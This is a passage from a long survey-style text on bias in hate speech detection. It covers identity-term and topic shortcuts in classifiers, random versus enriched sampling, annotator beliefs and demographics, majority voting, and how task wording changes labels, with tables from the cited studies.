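Markov and colleagues found that their own models could classify the fragment "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because annotators had marked 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase as undesired. These examples came from HateCheck, so handwritten examples can cause the same problem as examples found by search. An early version also classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The # symbol raised hate scores too, probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets.

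To see how common such shortcuts were, the team deleted words from training texts until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. About 97% of the key words and phrases they identified this way were unsafe. This suggests that the classifier usually relied on relevant words in those texts, but the test didn't measure how often the classifier wrongly flags new, harmless posts about a group.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) had already described this problem in a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The table shows how often some identity terms appeared in the data. The last column estimates how many of the comments containing each term were toxic, assuming that 9.6% of all training comments were toxic, as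 in the test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but they show a large gap between "gay" and "heterosexual". The dataset was closer to a random sample than most. Its creators started with random comments and added more by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Some of the association therefore probably reflects how people used the words on Wikipedia, and a fully random sample might have reduced it without removing it. The classifier learned a pattern from people who used "gay" as an insult and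 wrongly applied it to people describing themselves.

### Topics and authors as shortcuts

Words that name no group can also become associated with hate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets, including a widely used collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators, and these were often sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in that collection.

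Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most about 5% were, so its false positive rate on these tweets was at least 68%. When the researchers removed 25 such topic words from the collection, the classifier's F1 score on it fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so the higher score had partly depended on those words.

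Other datasets had skews that could affect particular groups more directly. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse, so a classifier trained on them might score a birthday greeting to someone called Nahid as more likely to be abusive.

However, the six datasets came from different sites, and Razo and Kübler (2020) argued in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that the source could matter more than the sampling method. They took near-random samples and samples selected by topic from each of two large collections. On abusive comments from Wikipedia, F1 was 0.66 with near-random sampling and 0.52 with topic sampling. On comments from news sites that used the Civil Comments platform, it was 0.34 and 0.29. F1 differed more between the sources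 than between the sampling methods.

Razo and Kübler's result weakens the claim that sampling explains most differences in classifier scores. It is less informative about false alarms on new posts, because they trained and tested on the same kind of sample. A classifier that learned to treat mentions of football as a sign of abuse could still score well in such a test.

A few prolific authors can also dominate a dataset. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection. Recognising those two users would be enough for an F1 of 0.87. A classifier that sees only text can do something similar by learning their favourite topics and phrasing.

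Two published systems had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this dataset. Both evaluations had let information from the test tweets into training, and correcting this reduced the scores to 0.73 and 0.80. When Arango and colleagues then made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35, even though the systems now only had to separate hateful tweets from the rest, not racism from sexism.

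To fix this, the researchers limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. They tested the two systems on a third dataset, about women and immigrants. Before the change, both detected about 13% of the hateful tweets. Afterwards they detected 64% and 87%, but their false positive rates rose from 4% and 7% to 58% and 68%. The new training set was also 42% hateful, up from 32%, so it is unclear how much of either increase came from limiting prolific authors.

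People who use a dataset often can't check whether a large share of its messages came from the same few users, because many datasets omit user identifiers to protect privacy. Arango and colleagues suggest that dataset makers at least disclose whether this is the case.

### Repairing the link

Dixon and colleagues tried to weaken the association by adding harmless uses of the affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, choosing enough for each term to bring the toxic share of texts containing it into line with the rest of the dataset. They also matched passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control model with the same number of randomly chosen passages added.

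To measure the result, they inserted identity terms into simple toxic and harmless sentences and added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, but rose slightly in the control model. The improvement therefore came from choosing passages with the right words, rather than merely adding data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Some gaps remained, and the improvement on short template sentences may not carry over fully to real posts.

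For OpenAI's repair, Markov and colleagues instead generated examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled a sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. These pairs can teach a classifier that an insult isn't hateful unless it targets people. But the published examples contain no harmless sentences about people, which a classifier needs in order to learn that "black women." is harmless.

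The team trained models on three datasets, each adding to the one before. The table gives average precision on a validation set from OpenAI's own traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Graphic violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.165 | 0.063 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| With 60,000 labelled production texts also added | 0.843 | 0.443 | 0.621 |

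The synthetic examples raised the hate score, but the labelled production texts raised it more than twice as much. Markov and colleagues did not report a model trained with the production texts but without the synthetic examples, so it is unclear how much the synthetic examples contributed to the final score. The effect of the synthetic examples also depended on the training method. When the team used a technique that encourages a model to treat public and production texts alike, adding the synthetic examples lowered the hate score slightly, from 0.491 to 0.476.

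With ordinary training, the score for graphic violence fell by almost half. Markov and colleagues don't explain why, but templates about selfish or foolish people may have caused the drop by making the few examples of graphic violence an even smaller part of the training set. A repair aimed at one category should therefore include checks on the others.

Average precision on general traffic doesn't measure identity-term bias. It can rise because a model finds more hate, even if the model treats harmless posts about gay people the same as before. Markov and colleagues say that the synthetic data reduced the bias somewhat but did not eliminate it. The word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, and "her" could raise its sexual-content score.

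Both methods also require developers to know which words to correct for. Dixon and colleagues worked from a list of 51 identity terms, which would not have included "commentator" or "Nahid". Wiegand and colleagues recommend looking for words that are unexpectedly associated with abuse and adding random posts that contain them. They warn that adding tweets about football would leave other words in the Waseem and Hovy collection skewed.

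By 2026, swap tests by Wang and Song suggested that large language models were less prone to false alarms caused by identity terms alone. The tests used template sentences, however, so they cannot show how the models treat a random sample of real posts.

### Random samples in eight languages

The two Twitter datasets by Tonneau and colleagues show the kind of tweets detectors have to classify without enrichment. For the 2026 audit, they drew 30,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They drew another 15,000 for each, with a higher chance of selection for tweets that got more likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes.

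The additional sample matters because a random sample of tweets doesn't represent what people see. About two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the random language samples received no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. A platform needs the random sample to measure how much hate its users write, but the sample weighted by engagement is better for estimating how much they see.

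The table shows the random samples for each language, with the average precision of the best conventional detector, which was Perspective in every case.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Share hateful | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
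| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |

In the 2026 audit, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, compared with 0.7% in HateDay, whose tweets came from the same day. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of hate. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, while the audit followed Twitter's policy, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. In German, where 66% of the hate in HateDay was political, the hateful share was 1.0% in HateDay and 0.25% in the audit. Even with a perfectly random sample, estimates of how common hate is therefore depend on how it is defined.

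Average precision had a mean of 0.21 across the five European languages and 0.06 across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Differences in base rate do not explain this gap. Turkish had the second-highest share of hate, which should make a high score easier, yet its score was only about four times what random ranking would achieve, compared with almost 200 times for Portuguese. Perspective may serve Turkish users poorly because it did not officially support their language when Tonneau and colleagues tested it for HateDay.

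In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of labelled examples available for a language or country and how well detectors performed. Detectors performed much better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries, and detectors missed it disproportionately often. Religious hate was less common on Twitter than in the datasets.

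This may help explain why English does poorly despite having the most resources. But it can't be the whole explanation, because English also trailed French, Spanish and Portuguese in the 2026 audit, where political hate did not count.

A detector tuned to a country can also depend on one definition of hate speech. On Nigerian tweets in HateDay, a local classifier had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Tonneau and colleagues noted that HateDay's guidelines were partly based on the definition used to train the local classifier. Under Twitter's definition in 2026, Perspective was the best detector on Nigerian tweets, at only 5%.

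The audit covers languages that make up about 54% of the original tweets posted that day. Tonneau and colleagues considered only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset. Japanese, the second most common language with 21% of tweets, is absent, as are Korean and Thai. The average results may therefore be too optimistic about languages that researchers have neglected.

### Choosing between random and enriched samples

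The main weakness of random samples is that they contain little hate. Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, only 706 were hateful. If a detector correctly detected 16 of the 32 hateful Portuguese tweets, its true recall could plausibly be from about 34% to 66%. Splitting those 32 tweets by target group would leave too few to compare hate against women with hate against migrants, for example.

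Larger samples would be expensive to annotate. At the Portuguese rate, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would require annotating about 940,000. With three annotators per tweet, that is 2.8 million labels, compared with 1.6 million in the entire 2026 audit. Enrichment is therefore hard to avoid when collecting training data, at least for rare categories.

Developers can reduce the distortion in an enriched sample if they know each text's chance of selection and every text had some chance. They can then give more weight to the kinds of text they undersampled and estimate what a random sample would have contained. Tonneau and colleagues point out that this fails for their engagement-weighted sample, because tweets without early engagement had no chance of selection. It also fails for a keyword search, which excludes every hateful post without the keywords. A random stream like OpenAI's keeps all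 texts eligible, although a small stream will still catch few rare cases.

Random samples contain little hate, but this is a much smaller problem for measuring false positives, which occur only on harmless posts. If an identity term appears in 1% of 30,000 tweets, developers have about 300 tweets to check, most of them probably harmless. For a rarer term, they can search for the word alone, without hostile phrases, and label a random selection of the results. This gives them many ordinary uses of the word without making it look more hateful than it is on the platform. They can train the classifier on some of these posts and use the rest to test whether it still treats the word as a sign of hate.

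## How annotators' identity and beliefs shape the labels

Adding ordinary posts about a group to a dataset helps only if annotators recognise them as ordinary. Dataset makers have used very different kinds of annotators. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compares five collections of English tweets. Researchers labelled two of the collections themselves, feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one, and crowd workers labelled the other two. In the largest collection, 48% of the crowd workers were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues point out that its creators did not consider whether these workers knew enough English for the task.

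The choice of annotators matters if other people would have labelled the same posts differently. People's labels differ more for some kinds of post than for others.

### Beliefs about race, free speech and tradition

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American crowd workers to rate the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearing that didn't refer to any group. No post had more than one of these features, so the researchers could distinguish reactions to dialect from reactions to swearing. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, giving their own opinion rather than applying a definition. They then answered questions about their identity, their politics and seven attitudes.

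The table shows how strongly some of these traits correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash means the researchers found no significant link.

| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
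| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

The racist beliefs scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Based on squared correlations, it accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for posts in African American English (AAE). Annotators who hold such beliefs may skew a dataset by both missing abuse of Black people and flagging AAE, but the first effect was far stronger in this study.

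Participants' identity mattered less than their beliefs. Women rated the anti-Black posts about a third of a standard deviation higher than men did. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time. Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts.

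Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white participants also gave similar ratings to AAE posts. With only about 83 Black participants, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that hiring Black annotators may not be enough to prevent dialect bias. Sap and colleagues suggest hiring people who speak AAE or understand that its features are not toxic in themselves, or reminding annotators that these features are not inherently toxic.

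In a second study, closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but Sap and colleagues reported no significant links between ratings of these posts and annotators' race, gender or politics. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for AAE posts containing a reclaimed slur.

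In what they call a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the racist beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. It could also have arisen because people low on the scale rated nearly all of these posts as racist, which would leave too little variation for a strong correlation.

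### Whether women and men label misogyny differently

Kirk and colleagues hired only women to label sexism, whereas just one of the three annotators for the Brazilian misogyny dataset was a woman. Research is inconsistent on whether annotators' gender affects the labels. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, contrast Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), who linked annotators' demographics to their labels, with Biester and colleagues (2022), who found few significant differences, especially by gender.

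Mohammadi and colleagues analysed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each judged sexist or not by six people. Their statistical model separated the influence of the tweet, the individual annotator, and the annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The demographic traits together accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in labels, and the tweet's content mattered much more.

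*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorted 174 men and 174 women into three clusters according to how they labelled tweets for sexism. Each cluster contained nearly equal numbers of men and women, and none of the demographic traits was significantly associated with cluster membership. The test could have missed small differences, and women and men might still disagree about particular kinds of post, such as backhanded compliments.

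When ratings do differ by gender, women do not always give the higher ones. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found that people who did not identify as women rated posts about women as more toxic than women did. However, all annotators were judging whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Women could answer from their own reactions, while the others had to guess how women would react and may have chosen higher ratings to be cautious.

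These results give little reason to expect an all-female panel to label misogyny very differently from a mixed one. A test of how candidates label sample posts, like the one Kirk and colleagues used, is probably a better guide to their work than their gender.

### Dialect bias in five Twitter datasets

In 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets, using the words and short phrases in each tweet as input. They compared how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and by people who mostly wrote in standard American English.

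Davidson and colleagues found these users with a language model that other researchers had built by matching the locations of tweets to census data. The model had learned which words were typical of areas with more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. The team selected users whose tweets, on average, scored at least 80% for the language of Black or white areas, which gave them 1.1 million tweets in the AAE group and 14.5 million in the standard English group.

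| Training dataset | Label | AAE group flagged | Standard English group flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
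| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Every classifier flagged the AAE group more often for at least one kind of abuse. The main exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy collection, which the classifier rarely assigned to either group. Most of the racist tweets in that collection were anti-Muslim, so the classifier had few examples of anti-Black racism to learn from.

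These are flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. If one group posted more abuse, some of the gap would reflect that difference rather than bias. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tweets from both groups that contained the same word.

The AAE group used the first word, a reclaimed variant of a racial slur, 15 times as often as the standard English group. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data flagged 58% of the AAE group's as hate speech and 65% of the standard English group's. This reversed the gap in hate flags, but the classifier still labelled more of the AAE group's tweets as offensive. The second word was a common insult to women. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the Founta data flagged 7.4% of the AAE group's as hate speech and 2.7% of the standard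 English group's.

By a rough estimate from these rates, tweets containing the reclaimed word account for about two-fifths of the overall gap in hate flags in both the Davidson and the Founta data. Many of the flags on these tweets are probably mistakes, because Black users typically use this variant harmlessly. The rest of the gap must come from other words and features of the tweets.

The method has several weaknesses as a test of racial bias. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, and some people who do are not African American. The 80% cut-off also excludes many people who switch between the two varieties. The language model identifies AAE partly through words that are more common in Black areas, and if annotators had marked those words as abusive, the selection itself would widen the gap. The study therefore compares two styles of writing and can't show how often a platform would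 flag Black users.

It is also unclear how much of the bias came from the annotators. A classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged tweets from the AAE group as sexist about twice as often. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that activists may share the biases of academics and crowd workers. But the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search that Waseem and Hovy had used, so the search could have skewed both datasets. Sampling also affected the 2017 Davidson data, because some of its search terms were common in AAE.

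### How a majority vote can outweigh the targeted group

Even if a dataset's annotators represent the public perfectly, a majority vote can hide the view of the people a post attacks. Suppose that 90% of a targeted group and 30% of everyone else would call a post hateful, and that the group makes up 10% of annotators. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator calls the post hateful is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

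A panel of five labels the post hateful if at least three members do, so the chance of a hateful label is

10 × 0.36³ × 0.64² + 5 × 0.36⁴ × 0.64 + 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.25.

If all five members came from the targeted group, the chance would be about 99%. The table also shows two panels with a fixed number of members from the group.

| Panel of five | Chance of a "hateful" label |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from all annotators | 25% |
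| One member of the targeted group and four others | 32% |
| Two members of the targeted group and three others | 57% |
| Five members of the targeted group | 99% |

About 59% of random five-person panels would have no member of the targeted group. Reserving one place for a member of the group helps only a little, because the other four can still outvote that person. Hiring more annotators at random makes the problem worse: with 25 people on the panel, the chance of a hateful label falls to about 7%, because a larger panel more reliably reflects the overall pool, in which only 36% would choose that label.

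The calculation doesn't show that the targeted group is right. Its members may recognise a coded insult that others miss, or they may read hostility into a harmless remark. But if a dataset records only "not hateful", its users can't tell that the two groups disagreed.

### Labels from targeted communities

To build ModelCitizens, Suvarna and colleagues took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups from the Toxigen dataset and used a language model to add a surrounding conversation to many of them, which gave them 6,822 items. They recruited 828 people in the United States and collected six ratings per item, three from members of the group that the post was about and three from outsiders.

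Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Some of this is probably chance, since two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts, but the ratings differed significantly overall. Outsiders more often called a post toxic when insiders considered it harmless, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw.

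Giving more weight to the targeted group could therefore sometimes mean removing fewer posts, unlike in the voting example above. The pattern might differ for real posts, because people write about their own groups in ways that machine-written text may not capture.

The researchers then tested existing detectors on 669 posts, treating the insiders' judgments as correct. The last column shows accuracy on posts with an added conversation.

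| Detector | All posts | Posts about Black people | Posts about women | Posts with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 50.7% | 69.2% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation system | 63.6% | 53.5% | 73.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 66.2% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ModelCitizens | 75.2% | 71.8% | 85.0% | 74.5% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a detector that labeled every post non-toxic would be about 60% accurate. Perspective was slightly less accurate than that, and OpenAI's moderation system was only slightly more accurate. Both were least accurate on posts about Black people.

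Most of the improvement in the last row came from training on this kind of post at all, rather than from using insiders' labels. The same Llama model scored 64.3% without this training, 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels, and 74.9% when trained on the majority vote of both groups. Training it on insiders' labels added another 0.3 points, or about two posts out of 669. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that insiders may provide a more reliable signal. The comparison with outsiders offers some support for this, but the test treated insiders' verdicts as the correct answers, which favours a model trained on their labels.

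### Why groups predict individuals poorly

If group membership strongly shaped labels, a model given an annotator's age, gender, race and education should be able to predict that person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a language model to predict each person's rating of each text. Their data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators, covering offensiveness, politeness, sentiment, intimacy and the safety of AI conversations.

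When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, demographic information improved the model's predictions a little, and an ID for each annotator improved them much more. Neither helped much for new annotators. The gains from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model had apparently used the combination to identify individuals and learned little about how groups rate texts.

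Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, found that demographic information did help when their models had fuller profiles of the annotators, including political ideology and sexuality. On a hate speech dataset, their best model predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for a model without demographic information. They argue that earlier work found no benefit because it looked at one trait at a time.

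However, they split their data by text, so most annotators appeared in both training and testing, and the model could again have used a detailed profile to recognise an individual annotator. The rival model also had to learn a separate output for each of more than 2,000 people, many of whom had labelled only about 20 texts. The experiment shows that profiles help predict the labels of known annotators, but it does not show that they would work for new ones.

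Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, used the same hate speech corpus but tested their models on annotators who had not appeared in training. They found that demographics help mainly with disputed posts. In one comparison, adding demographics raised the rate at which a model ranked hateful examples above harmless ones from 64.7% to 66.0% when the test posts caused more disagreement, but made almost no difference when they caused little.

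Some disagreement may not match any division of annotators into groups. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for comments whose ratings formed separate peaks, such as many very low and many very high scores. They then checked whether any possible group of three or more annotators would remove the split. In two datasets with about five or six ratings per comment, some comments stayed split under every grouping. The small number of annotators per comment may partly explain this. Five people's ratings can easily be so scattered that no three are close, whereas among 70 people, three will almost always agree.

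Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos nevertheless found statistically significant links between race or gender and these splits in all four of their datasets. Their score runs from −1 to 1, but their explanation of what a positive value means contradicts their formula, so only the score's size is informative. Most of the significant scores were below 0.2 in size. The largest, 0.53, was for transgender annotators, but it was based on only 31 ratings.

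In one dataset from the same analysis, the splits had a significant link with a variable that appears to record whether annotators had themselves been targets of toxic comments. The effect was very small, with scores of 0.03 for people who had been targets and −0.002 for the rest.

Annotators' inconsistency also limits how well any model could predict their labels. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time, so even a person's earlier label doesn't reliably predict their next one.

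Differences between groups of annotators can do harm even when group membership only weakly predicts individual labels, because majority voting can turn a small difference between groups into a larger one in the dataset. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would call a post misogynistic. In a balanced pool, gender would account for only about 1% of the variation in individual labels, so it would hardly improve a model that predicts them. But by majority vote, a panel of five women would label the post misogynistic 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a panel of five men.

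### Keeping every annotator's label

Publishing each annotator's label, rather than only the majority label, would let users of a dataset see which posts annotators disagreed about. Users could also weight the labels differently, such as by giving more weight to those from members of the group that a post attacks. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset makers also measure and report annotators' relevant attitudes. In their study, beliefs about racism and free speech were more informative than race or gender.

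Xu and Jurgens describe three ways to train models on such data. The oldest assumes that every text has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. This works well for removing careless answers, but in the voting example it could treat members of the targeted group as unreliable because they often disagree with the other annotators. NUTMEG, a 2025 variant, addresses this by estimating a separate true label for each demographic group.

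In the second approach, a model reads the text once and makes a separate prediction for each annotator, which requires many labels per person. The third approach represents each annotator as a list of numbers, which the model learns from that person's labels and combines with the text. Because annotators with similar labelling habits end up with similar numbers, this approach can handle thousands of people who have each labelled only a few posts.

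Predicting who would object to a post doesn't settle whether a moderator should remove it. Xu and Jurgens note that fairness research on these models mostly describes how they treat different groups, without deciding how they should treat them. Jury Learning, a 2022 method that Zhang and Çöltekin describe, has the operator explicitly choose the make-up of an imaginary jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. The operator could give women half the seats when a post is about women, but would have to defend that decision to users.

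Keeping every label also preserves views that a platform may not want to follow. An annotator who finds anti-Black posts harmless because of racist beliefs can be in the minority, and so can a Black annotator who recognises a coded insult. The labels alone don't show which of them deserves more weight. Information about the annotators can help, but it creates a privacy risk. Experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a few demographic traits can be enough to single out a person.

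To limit how often it has to choose between groups, a platform could act automatically when the targeted group and other annotators agree, and send the post to a human reviewer when they disagree. In the voting example, the reviewer would learn that 90% of the targeted group and 30% of others considered the post hateful. Reviewers would still need a policy for such cases, and the platform would need enough labels from each group to detect the disagreement.

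## How the wording of the task changes the labels

A person who finds a post harmless may still say that it breaks a platform's rules, or that it would offend someone else. Labels therefore depend on annotator framing, which is everything the task tells or shows annotators before and while they label. Framing has four main parts:

- The question, such as "Does this post offend you?" or "Could this post offend anyone?"
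- The definition, which can be a single sentence or many pages of guidelines.
- The order and layout of the questions.
- Information about people, such as the author's likely race or a reminder of the annotator's own experiences.

Researchers have tested these parts by giving the same posts to several groups of annotators and framing the task differently for each group. The choice of posts then can't explain why the groups' labels differ.

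### Telling annotators about the author

Davidson and colleagues (2019) left unclear how much dialect bias came from annotators. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined the annotators' role more directly in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used two of the same datasets, the 2017 Davidson data and the Founta data, and estimated how closely each tweet resembled AAE.

Tweets closer to African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta data (0.355). The correlations with hate labels were weaker, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta. Leaving out tweets with a reclaimed racial slur reduced the Founta hate correlation to 0.05, but no single word explained the correlations with offensive and abusive labels.

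The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets from the same dataset. The Davidson classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The corresponding rates for the Founta classifier's "abusive" label were 26.0% and 4.5%. The Founta classifier made the opposite error more often on white-aligned English, where it marked 30.5% of the abusive, hateful or spam tweets as ordinary, compared with 4.2% of those in AAE.

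Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the Davidson classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Its accuracy and false positive rate on AAE tweets can both be correct only if at most about 12% of those tweets were labelled non-offensive, which left the classifier few chances to flag one wrongly.

The bias carried over to other tweets. On average, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets from a much larger collection a 38.7% chance of being offensive, and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. In another collection, from 4,132 Twitter users who had stated their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. Most studies of dialect bias have to guess authors' race from their writing, but this comparison uses self-reported race. Sap and colleagues state that it assumes neither group's tweets are more toxic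 on average.

The researchers tested whether framing could reduce the bias, using 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowd workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Each group gave five ratings per tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets. They could also answer "maybe".

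| What annotators saw | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the annotator.

The information about the author may not have caused the whole drop, because the instructions for both informed groups also stated that certain words are harmless in AAE. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also did not establish which tweets were abusive, so it is unclear whether the labels became more accurate. Some annotators may have excused real abuse because they thought the author was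 Black.

The wording of the question affected the labels at least as much as the information given to workers. Workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of African American English (AAE) tweets could offend anyone, but that only 26.9% offended them personally. A dataset maker who asks the broader question will therefore collect many more "offensive" labels from the same people.

The author's identity affects labels more for some slurs than for others. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined whether annotators would report tweets containing reclaimed slurs, depending on whether the author belonged to the targeted group. Their decisions depended more on the author's identity for an insult to women and an anti-gay slur, and more on whether the tweet seemed derogatory for a racial slur. When annotators considered a tweet derogatory, they tended to make the same decision regardless of who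 wrote it, which eases the worry that knowing the author's identity leads people to excuse abuse.

Perspective can't reproduce these judgements, because it gives a tweet the same score whoever wrote it. A platform that wanted its classifier to take account of the author would have to collect or guess its users' race and sexuality.

### Personal opinion or written rule

Annotators who are told facts about an author still decide for themselves what counts as hateful, but guidelines can settle much of that question for them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the terms descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply written guidelines. Disagreement is useful information in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation it points to an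 annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines.

To compare the approaches, the researchers took 200 tweets from the 2017 Davidson data on which the original three annotators had split two to one. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups, each with 10 men and 10 women. Each worker labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
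|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
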